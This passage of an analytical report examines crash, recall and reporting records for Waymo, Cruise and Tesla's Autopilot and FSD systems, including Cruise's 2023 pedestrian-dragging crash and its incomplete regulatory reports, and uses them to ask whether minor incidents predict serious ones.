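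The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, because the period after it was about six times as long as the period between the faulty release and the fix.

### Closed freeway lanes

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. That month, police chased one couple's car as it sped through a construction zone (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

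NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo halted or limited its freeway driving after each cluster. It then released an update that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that entered a closure. All 3,871 affected vehicles had the update by June 29.

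Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo released an update meant to reduce how often the cars encountered closed lanes. Three days later, three Waymos entered a coned-off stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

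California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles for the closed-lane problem. It reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a permanent remedy.

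These events are harder to count because they come in clusters. Of the 24 known entries into closed lanes in 2026, 15 happened on three days. When several cars meet the same closure with the same software, their entries are closer to one repeated failure than to several independent ones. Waymo doesn't publish enough freeway mileage data for outsiders to work out whether the June update reduced the rate.

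### Flooded roads and police hand signals

Waymo's other two recalls in 2026 each followed a single event. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo began keeping its cars away from fast roads the same day, at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This remedy depends on Waymo predicting where the floods will be.

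Waymo filed the recall for police hand signals on the same day as its November recall for closed lanes. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions at an intersection but was in a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had evidently failed to stay stopped once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo had finished updating its software by November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

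### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day and said the child had minor injuries.

NHTSA opened an inquiry five days later into whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place, including whether it obeyed the speed limit, and what it did after the impact (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB is also investigating. Neither agency has established that the software was defective. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, but might have driven past the school more slowly.

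The collision also weakens one of Waymo's arguments about school buses. In its December 2025 filing, Waymo pointed out that its cars' pedestrian sensors kept working while they passed the buses. But a car with working sensors may still be unable to stop for a child who runs out from behind a large vehicle, and a stopped school bus hides children even better than an SUV does.

### Grading the events by what could have happened

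Waymo's events differ much more in SIF potential, the realistic chance of a death or life-altering injury, than in their outcomes:

| Failure | Known events | Reported harm | What could have made it serious | SIF potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | 1 collision | Damage to the car | A much faster approach, which is unlikely in an alley | Low |
| Towed pickup | 2 collisions | No injuries | A much higher closing speed | Low to moderate |
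| Gates and chains | 16 collisions | No injuries | A fast approach, or a barrier that guarded a real danger | Low to moderate |
| Police hand signals | 1 collision | Not specified | Fast cross traffic, or somebody on foot | Moderate to high |
| Flooded road | 1 entry | Nobody inside | A passenger and deeper water | High |
| School buses | 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta | No collisions in Waymo's filing | A child crossing a moment earlier or later | High |
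| Closed freeway lanes | 24 entries | None reported | A worker or a parked machine in the lane | High |
| Child in Santa Monica | 1 collision | Minor injuries | A higher impact speed | High |

Another coder could reasonably rate several of these one step higher or lower. Collisions with gates are the hardest to rate without knowing the speeds. A chain across a car-park entrance is likely to damage little more than the paint, but a rigid bar can break through a windscreen, and some barriers close a road because there is a hole behind them.

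The danger of passing a stopped school bus is easier to judge, even though it causes no damage. The Austin student was already crossing when the car moved off. Other cases were less dangerous. In the first event that Waymo traced to the fault, its car had slowed to 5 mph, a speed at which a car can stop almost at once. Still, the school bus violations should rank as more dangerous than the gate collisions, and a ranking by physical contact would reverse that order.

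### Whether the recalls prevented anything

This record could mean that Waymo found the precursors of serious crashes and removed them in time. The evidence is strongest for barrier collisions, because there were enough of them to estimate a rate. Waymo hit at least 16 barriers in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, it would have hit about 70 more over the next 220 million miles, to June 2026, if it had changed nothing. The true number could be quite different, since the service has moved into new areas.

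Even so, nobody can say how many injuries the fix prevented. Sixteen collisions without an injury are compatible with any injury risk up to about 17% per collision, so anywhere from none to about a dozen of another 70 collisions could have injured someone.

This reading is much weaker for school buses and closed lanes because Waymo's cars kept passing buses and entering closures after the first remedy fixed the specific error the company had found. The later events may have other causes. If so, each recall removed one way a serious crash could happen but left others.

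The opposite reading is that these events were never precursors, because no serious Waymo crash is known to have started with any of these errors. In at least six of the seven crashes that were or looked serious, someone else ran into the Waymo, so the recalls would have been a poor basis for forecasting Waymo's serious crashes.

But the record is too short to support this reading. Even if all 25 documented school-bus violations ended without a collision, that would be compatible with a collision rate of one in nine. Also, if Waymo fixes a fault in time, the fault never causes the crash that would prove it was a precursor, so the absence of such a crash does not show whether the recall was necessary.

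Whether a minor collision resembles a fatal one also depends on how broadly the mechanism is defined, since a definition can be broad enough to cover almost any minor collision or narrow enough to cover none. Uber's software mispredicted Elaine Herzberg's path and Waymo's mispredicted the towed pickup's. But Uber's had discarded the record of her movements, while Waymo's misjudged an unusual combination of vehicles, so fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.

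The better test is how many more things have to go wrong before somebody dies. A Waymo that hits a pole while parking is several steps away from a fatal crash, but one that drives at speed into a lane where people are working may be only one step away, and Waymos have now done this repeatedly. California's regulator was therefore right to act before anyone was hurt. The restriction also creates some risk, since freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads and some of the lost freeway trips will move onto city streets. But Waymo has a long record of few serious crashes on those streets and no comparable record in freeway construction zones.

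## Cruise's record before the October 2023 pedestrian-dragging crash

Unlike Waymo, Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, issued a recall after a serious injury. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

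Before the October 2023 crash, Cruise had issued two recalls, and its cars had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency crews. The company had also published figures suggesting that its cars crashed far less often than human drivers. Parts of this record were worrying, but none of the known events showed that a Cruise car might drive off with a person underneath it.

### Two crashes that led to recalls

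The first recall followed a crash on June 3, 2022, one day after California regulators allowed Cruise to begin commercial service. A Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car moved out of a lane for buses and right turns and went straight. The Cruise car braked hard partway through its turn, and the other car hit its right rear. MarketBeat (2022) reported that people in both vehicles had minor injuries and that police found the other driver most at fault.

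Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) traces the braking to a safety feature called the reflexive planner, which could brake hard to avoid a predicted collision. The recall covered 80 vehicles. According to The Washington Times (2022), the software had made 123,560 unprotected left turns before the crash. By the rule of three, even if none of those turns had led to a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash every 41,000 turns. A fault that appears only when another driver does something unusual can easily go undetected over that many turns.

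The second recall followed a collision on March 23, 2023 with an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link. InsideEVs quotes Cruise's explanation that the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section and braked too late when the bus slowed. The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

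The collision hurt nobody, and Cruise updated the software two days later. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 300 vehicles. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the collision a rare kind of fender bender.

### Stalled cars, a fire truck and federal inquiries

Cruise's most visible problem in 2023 was stalled cars. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes growing tension between Cruise and San Francisco over cars that blocked streets and interfered with emergency crews. In August, a long line of stalled Cruise cars clogged the city's North Beach district. Later that month, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger in the car. The California DMV then told Cruise to halve its fleet.

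Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the interference with emergency crews gave ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. The argument is reasonable, because a safety driver could have moved a stalled vehicle and would almost certainly have kept the car stopped after it ran over somebody. But the stalls did not reveal the fault in the October crash, in which the car moved when it should have stayed still.

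NHTSA opened an inquiry in December 2022 into whether Cruise's cars braked too hard or became immobilised in traffic. It didn't open one into how they drove near pedestrians until October 16, 2023, two weeks after the dragging. NHTSA cited four incidents in that second inquiry, including the October crash. Cruise had reported two of them to NHTSA, and the other two had appeared only on social media. Companies don't have to report near-misses, so a regulator relying on crash reports could easily have missed a pattern of driving too close to pedestrians.

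### Collision rates that depended on the benchmark

Cruise's published statistics were much more reassuring. The company compared its first million miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco and claimed 65% fewer collisions overall, 94% fewer in which its car was the primary contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

The human benchmark came from a University of Michigan paper that combined two studies of leased ride-hail cars, one by Michigan and one by Virginia Tech. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, examined it and calculated rates from other public records:

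| San Francisco driving | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Human ride-hail drivers, Michigan study | 36.2 |
| Human ride-hail drivers, Virginia Tech study | 50.5 |
| Human ride-hail drivers, combined estimate | 64.9 |
| Human Uber drivers, 2020 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless without fares | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless with fares | 63.9 |

The combined estimate is higher than either study's own rate. This could be because each study missed crashes that the other found, but Chen and Shladover warn that the method may have counted some crashes twice. The method also used a crash rate for the whole city that was higher than the rate the researchers had identified with high confidence in a small part of it.

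Cruise's crash rate was about four times that of Uber drivers but slightly below the combined benchmark. The Uber comparison probably overstates the difference, because Uber drivers may not report every minor collision.

Chen and Shladover's Cruise rates may also be too high. They count 44 crashes over 727,066 miles, although Cruise had already published results for its first million miles. Cruise's claim of 65% fewer collisions implies about 23 per million miles. At that rate, 44 crashes would correspond to about 1.9 million miles, which is plausible because Cruise had driven more than five million by October 2023. If Cruise drove the missing miles under permits that the state data leave out, much of the disagreement could come from mileage.

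The injury counts were too small to support a firm conclusion. A 74% reduction from the Michigan benchmark implies about three collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. The 95% interval for a count of three corresponds to a reduction of between 25% and 95%. In Chen and Shladover's data, two of Cruise's 44 crashes involved an injury, while Uber drivers would have had about 2.7 injury crashes over the same mileage.

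The record also contained little evidence about how safe the cars were around pedestrians. The October crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, drivers would average about 1.7 pedestrian-injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about 18% of the time by chance. More importantly, Cruise had no experience of how its cars behaved after injuring a pedestrian.

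### The crash, second by second

The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and General Motors, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, supplied the technical analysis. The public version of that analysis is heavily redacted, and Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Its timings still allow a detailed reconstruction:

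| Seconds from contact | Cruise's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise's lane and enters the next one |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | A human-driven Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise's software commands braking and steering |
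| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The Cruise stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

After a collision, the software estimated which side of the car had been hit, using the positions of the objects it had been tracking. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

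Because the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, the car tried to pull over out of traffic. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the software should have allowed it to stay, but Cruise's map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for another place to stop. Exponent calls the misclassification the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor.

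The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not track them or identify them as part of a person. The car stopped after 20 feet because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### The first contact and the decision to move

The Cruise car had little chance of avoiding the pedestrian if it waited to brake until she fell into its lane. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the software would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed there. Human drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Earlier braking would still have reduced the impact speed.

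A more cautious car might have avoided the pedestrian by slowing down earlier. Exponent suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up while she was crossing its lane, because California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

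The pull-over is much harder to excuse. The car had stopped, and nothing forced it to move again a twentieth of a second later. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Exponent itself concludes that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. Nobody can say exactly how much each stage contributed to the woman's injuries, but the dragging added a danger that the car could have avoided by staying stopped.

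### Looking for a precursor

Of the earlier crashes, the bus collision is technically the most similar to the October crash. In both, part of a nearby object was hidden from the sensors, and the software acted on a wrong estimate of the object's position or motion. The bus error affected when the car braked before impact, while the October error affected how the car responded after impact. Cruise's fix for articulated vehicles would not have kept the car still in October.

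The 2022 left-turn crash resembles the pedestrian-dragging crash in a different way. Hard braking and pulling over were both meant to make the car safer, but both put somebody in greater danger. An engineer could have concluded from the 2022 crash that every emergency manoeuvre needs testing in situations where it makes things worse. That would have been a good reason to examine the pull-over, but the crash gave no specific sign that the pull-over was faulty.

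Earlier incidents near pedestrians might have been better warnings of the first contact, especially if they showed cars failing to slow for people in the road, but they would have been less useful for predicting the dragging. Exponent found that the software's intermittent failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian did not cause the car to pull over, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. To respond correctly, the software needed her location. Better recognition of pedestrians ahead of the car might therefore not have fixed the fault.

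The most useful precursors would have been minor collisions after which the software recorded the wrong side of impact and then pulled the car over. If the robotaxi had only scraped another car's bumper, pulling over would have done no harm and would have looked like good behaviour, particularly to a city angry about stalled robotaxis. Cruise could have searched its logs for such cases, but Exponent investigated only the October crash, so outsiders don't know whether there were any.

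Cruise could still have found the problem without an earlier incident. In a basic safety review, it could have asked what the car would do with a person trapped underneath, and whether it should ever move before someone had checked. Koopman suggests that criticism of stalled cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly after a collision. There is no direct evidence for this, but Cruise did have an incentive to do so. If it did, its effort to reduce stalls, which were common but minor, made a rare and much worse problem more likely.

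The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it, citing the cars' overall driving and safety record. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The overall record was a poor basis for the decision. Millions of miles without injuring a pedestrian could show that such crashes were rare, but not that the cars would respond safely when one happened, and in the only case Cruise had, the response had failed badly.

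### What the crash reports left out

Cruise's internal systems first graded the crash, the worst in the company's history, as minor after remote staff described it as a "minor collision". Cruise took about two hours to raise it to the highest severity level. During that time, contractors at the scene photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved. A count of serious incidents taken before Cruise changed the grade would have omitted the crash.

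The written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete. The Standing General Order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first report did not mention the pull-over or the dragging. In its ten-day update, Cruise reported nothing new. It added the movement only in its third report, in early November, after General Motors pressed for it. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on October 3, so the agency could see what the reports left out. But a researcher using only the written reports would have thought the car stopped and did not move again.

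Some Cruise employees believed that the reports had to describe only the collision, and a company lawyer drafted an explanation that called this Cruise's "usual practice". If Cruise had written its earlier reports the same way, they would have left out pull-over problems like the one in October. Outsiders therefore can't treat the absence of such problems in those reports as evidence that there were none.

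Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees meant to mislead regulators. It concluded that they had relied on showing a video, which connection problems interrupted, and had failed to explain the dragging. It interviewed only Cruise's side, not the regulators. Whether or not the omissions were deliberate, they made the data less reliable, because a company can report every crash and still leave out the detail that would reveal a dangerous fault.

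The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then paused driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to install an update that it said would have kept the car still. Vogt resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over its incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

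## Crash patterns of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Most Teslas with automated steering have a driver who can stop the car, unlike Cruise's robotaxi, which had nobody on board. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems, which means the driver must supervise them. Autopilot keeps a set distance from the car ahead and steers within a lane. FSD also handles turns, junctions and city streets. Tesla's driverless taxis have a separate and much shorter record.

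### Two failures at once

For a software error to cause a serious crash in a supervised car, the driver must also fail to correct it in time:

serious crashes per mile = dangerous software errors per mile × probability that the driver fails to correct an error × probability that the resulting crash is serious

Better software lowers the first term but can raise the second, because drivers who rarely need to intervene may stop watching the road. In this invented example, an update cuts errors by 90%, and drivers go from missing one error in 1,000 to missing one in 50:

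| Per million miles | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous software errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the driver corrects | 999 | 98 |
| Crashes | 1 | 2 |

Takeovers fall by 90% while crashes double. Real drivers may not become this careless, and the update would make the car safer as long as their miss rate rose less than tenfold. But takeovers could fall in either case, so a decline in takeovers alone can't show whether crashes rose or fell.

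Inattention can also raise the third term, because a driver who never notices a hazard hits it at full speed, whereas one who notices it late may still brake before impact.

### Trucks crossing the road

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and the car kept going at 74 mph. The driver didn't brake either, although he could have seen the truck in time. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

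Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autopilot only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software didn't enforce this. The NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. After the crash, Tesla made the hands-off warnings come sooner, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

On March 1, 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car was travelling at 69 mph and that the driver took no evasive action and died when the trailer tore off the roof. Tesla said Autopilot's vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck", according to IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*. The car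 had detected no pressure on the wheel for 7.7 seconds, which Tesla said was too short to trigger a warning.

The Williston crash was a precursor of the Delray Beach crash in the strict sense, because both combined poor detection of crossing traffic with an inattentive driver. Investigators could identify from one crash the type that would happen again, and the restriction the NTSB recommended would probably have kept Autopilot off in Delray Beach. They couldn't determine from that crash how often others like it would occur.

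The public record contains no minor events that could have warned of the Williston crash. NHTSA's first Autopilot inquiry, which followed that crash, covered 43,781 cars. Its summary table lists no complaints or crashes, not even the one in Williston. Other drivers may well have braked for crossing trucks that Autopilot missed, but no count of those takeovers is public.

### Stopped emergency vehicles

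In another pattern, a harmless crash came first. On January 22, 2018, a Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. Autopilot no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 21 mph towards its set speed of 80 mph. It detected a stationary object about half a second before hitting the fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The truck was empty, according to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). The crash had high potential for serious injury or death, because a firefighter could have been standing behind the truck.

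By June 2022, NHTSA had identified 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists 15 injuries and one death in these crashes. The Culver City crash was the earliest of the 16, so an analyst who considered how else it could have ended would have had good reason to expect a death.

Counting warnings to inattentive drivers would have been less useful. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, nine drivers had received no hands-off warning until the last minute before impact. All 11 had their hands on the wheel, which was Tesla's test of attention, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

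### The 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been on at or before the crash. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
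| Driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta, an earlier version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

In the third type, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel automatic steering but didn't notice that it was off. The car then drifted out of its lane without slowing down, because cruise control was still on.

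NHTSA focused on the first three types, which account for 467 crashes. All 13 fatal crashes among them were frontal. If the three types had been equally deadly, the chance of this would have been less than one in 10,000. Tesla could have eliminated more than half of the 467 crashes without preventing any of those deaths, so the total is a poor guide to the risk of death.

In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible, it was visible for at least five seconds, which left time to react. Of the 135 drivers whose responses NHTSA could reconstruct, 82% either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. The sample includes only crashes, so 82% is not the share of software errors that drivers miss. Estimating that share, the second term of the product, would require a count of the errors that drivers corrected.

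NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that Tesla's system encouraged too much confidence and did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. Autopilot also resisted when a driver tried to steer, and switched off its own steering if the driver persisted. Rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, making them more likely to miss an error.

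### The recall and the crashes after it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. The recall's software update made some warnings more prominent, added checks on driver attention and suspended Autopilot for a week if the driver repeatedly ignored warnings. By mid-2025, 98.6% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars:

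| Type of crash | Share of 467 earlier crashes | Share of 20 crashes after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 45% | 45% (9) |
| Lost grip | 31% | 30% (6) |
| Steering accidentally switched off | 24% | 25% (5) |

The update hadn't eliminated any of the three types. It could have halved all of them without changing their shares, so these shares don't show whether crashes became less frequent. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would help answer that question.

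The update itself gave better reasons for doubt. Testers found that covering the camera that watches the driver did not change when the warnings began. The feature meant to prevent accidental loss of steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who enabled it could turn it off again. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries in the 20 crashes, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because at the earlier rate of 13 fatal crashes in 467, a set of 20 crashes would include no fatal ones more than half the time.

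### The missing minor crashes and takeovers

According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data from Autopilot crashes severe enough to trigger airbags or similar devices, such as seat-belt tensioners. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US involve an airbag deployment, so Tesla may not receive data from most crashes. It can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact damages its antenna.

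Federal rules also exempt takeovers and most minor driver-assistance crashes from reporting, so the public record for Tesla's supervised cars consists mostly of serious crashes. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with automation on. Nine years later, NHTSA was still requesting Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode as part of a single investigation (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

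Even the severe crashes are hard for outsiders to study. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 Tesla reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of them, along with the software version. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Lambert thinks Tesla's systems drive more miles than any rival's, so the large number of reports doesn't show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous. But without narratives, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can reliably tell whether a new fatal crash repeats an old pattern.

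NHTSA has received many complaints about less severe events, some of which did not lead to a known pattern of serious crashes. For example, drivers complained that Autopilot braked suddenly at speed with nothing ahead. NHTSA opened an inquiry and later closed it because of a "low demonstrated hazard", but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

NHTSA also closed an inquiry into a feature that lets owners summon their cars across a car park, citing few incidents and low severity, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. Electrek reports that snow blocked the cameras in at least two of the collisions and that the software failed to detect the blockage. The same failure could be much more dangerous at higher speeds.

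### FSD in glare, fog and dust

FSD has had a similar problem at high speed. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, so FSD now depends on cameras to detect the road ahead. It is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust reduces the cameras' visibility too much. In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian in poor visibility, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

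NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also had trouble identifying relevant crashes in its data, which NHTSA believes could have caused underreporting.

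Glare can prevent the software from detecting a hazard and dazzle the driver at the same time. In another invented example, a car drives 1% of its miles in glare, where the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 20% of these errors. On the other miles, the software makes one every 100,000 miles and the driver misses 1%. Over a million miles, glare would cause about two crashes and all other conditions about 0.1. A company that tested drivers' attention only in good visibility would greatly underestimate the risk.

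### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten incidents caused a total of 23 injuries, and none was fatal. The most common complaints were that cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

These incidents are the closest thing to public data on the base of FSD's pyramid, but they can't be used to estimate how often violations lead to crashes. Although 14 of the 58 ended in a crash, owners are unlikely to file a federal complaint every time they stop the car from running a light.

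Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error, and Tesla has since acted to fix it. Some cars stopped fully at a red light and then drove into the intersection. A driver who sees the car stop may reasonably relax, and then has very little time to react. Even an attentive driver might fail to prevent a crash after such an error.

NHTSA is also examining Tesla's crash-reporting practices, according to Electrek. Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that journalists had identified three more deaths in the redacted federal records. Tesla reported that one of its systems was in use in these crashes, but this does not establish that the system caused them.

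### Tesla's claim that FSD is ten times safer

Tesla executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Reuters found that Tesla reached this figure by comparing its airbag-deployment crashes to all US crashes, including minor ones. In June 2026, two senators asked NHTSA whether it had checked the claim.

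Based on the 18% figure, a fleet with an average crash rate would appear roughly 5.6 times safer than average if analysts counted only its airbag crashes but everyone else's police-reported crashes. Correcting for this mismatch would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 1.8 times. Tesla also compared its cars with an older national fleet that has fewer safety features, which could account for some of the remaining advantage.

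Supervised driving may still be safer than ordinary driving, but even a fair comparison couldn't show how safe the software would be alone.

Carscoops also reports that a Tesla manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives. The estimate is for a scenario in which Teslas using FSD replace every vehicle in the US, where about 39,000 people die on the roads each year. Unless Tesla based the estimate on a comparison of deaths, it must have assumed that FSD would reduce deaths by the same proportion as less severe crashes.

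The latest crash counts are worse for Tesla but just as hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 airbag crashes in supervised Teslas from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Some of the increase must come from greater use. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven, and that a larger share of FSD driving is now in cities, which alone could raise the crash rate.

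### Robotaxi and Cybercab

Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its Robotaxi service on January 22, 2026. These cars run a modified version of FSD, but FSD's record under supervision is weak evidence of how safe they are. In the first invented example, the improved software made an error every 10,000 miles but crashed only every 500,000 miles because the driver corrected most of the errors. Without a driver to correct it, the same software would crash every 10,000 miles.

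Motorhead counts 19 crashes with a monitor on board, two of which injured someone. The driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly two million miles through September, including one that sent someone to hospital. One injury crash over that distance is compatible with any rate up to about 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so Tesla's driverless cars could be safer or more dangerous than Waymo's.

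The driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The increase could reflect a growing fleet, which can't be checked without monthly mileage. The total of 24 crashes also can't support the newsletter's claim that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than human drivers, because it includes minor crashes that records of human driving often miss.

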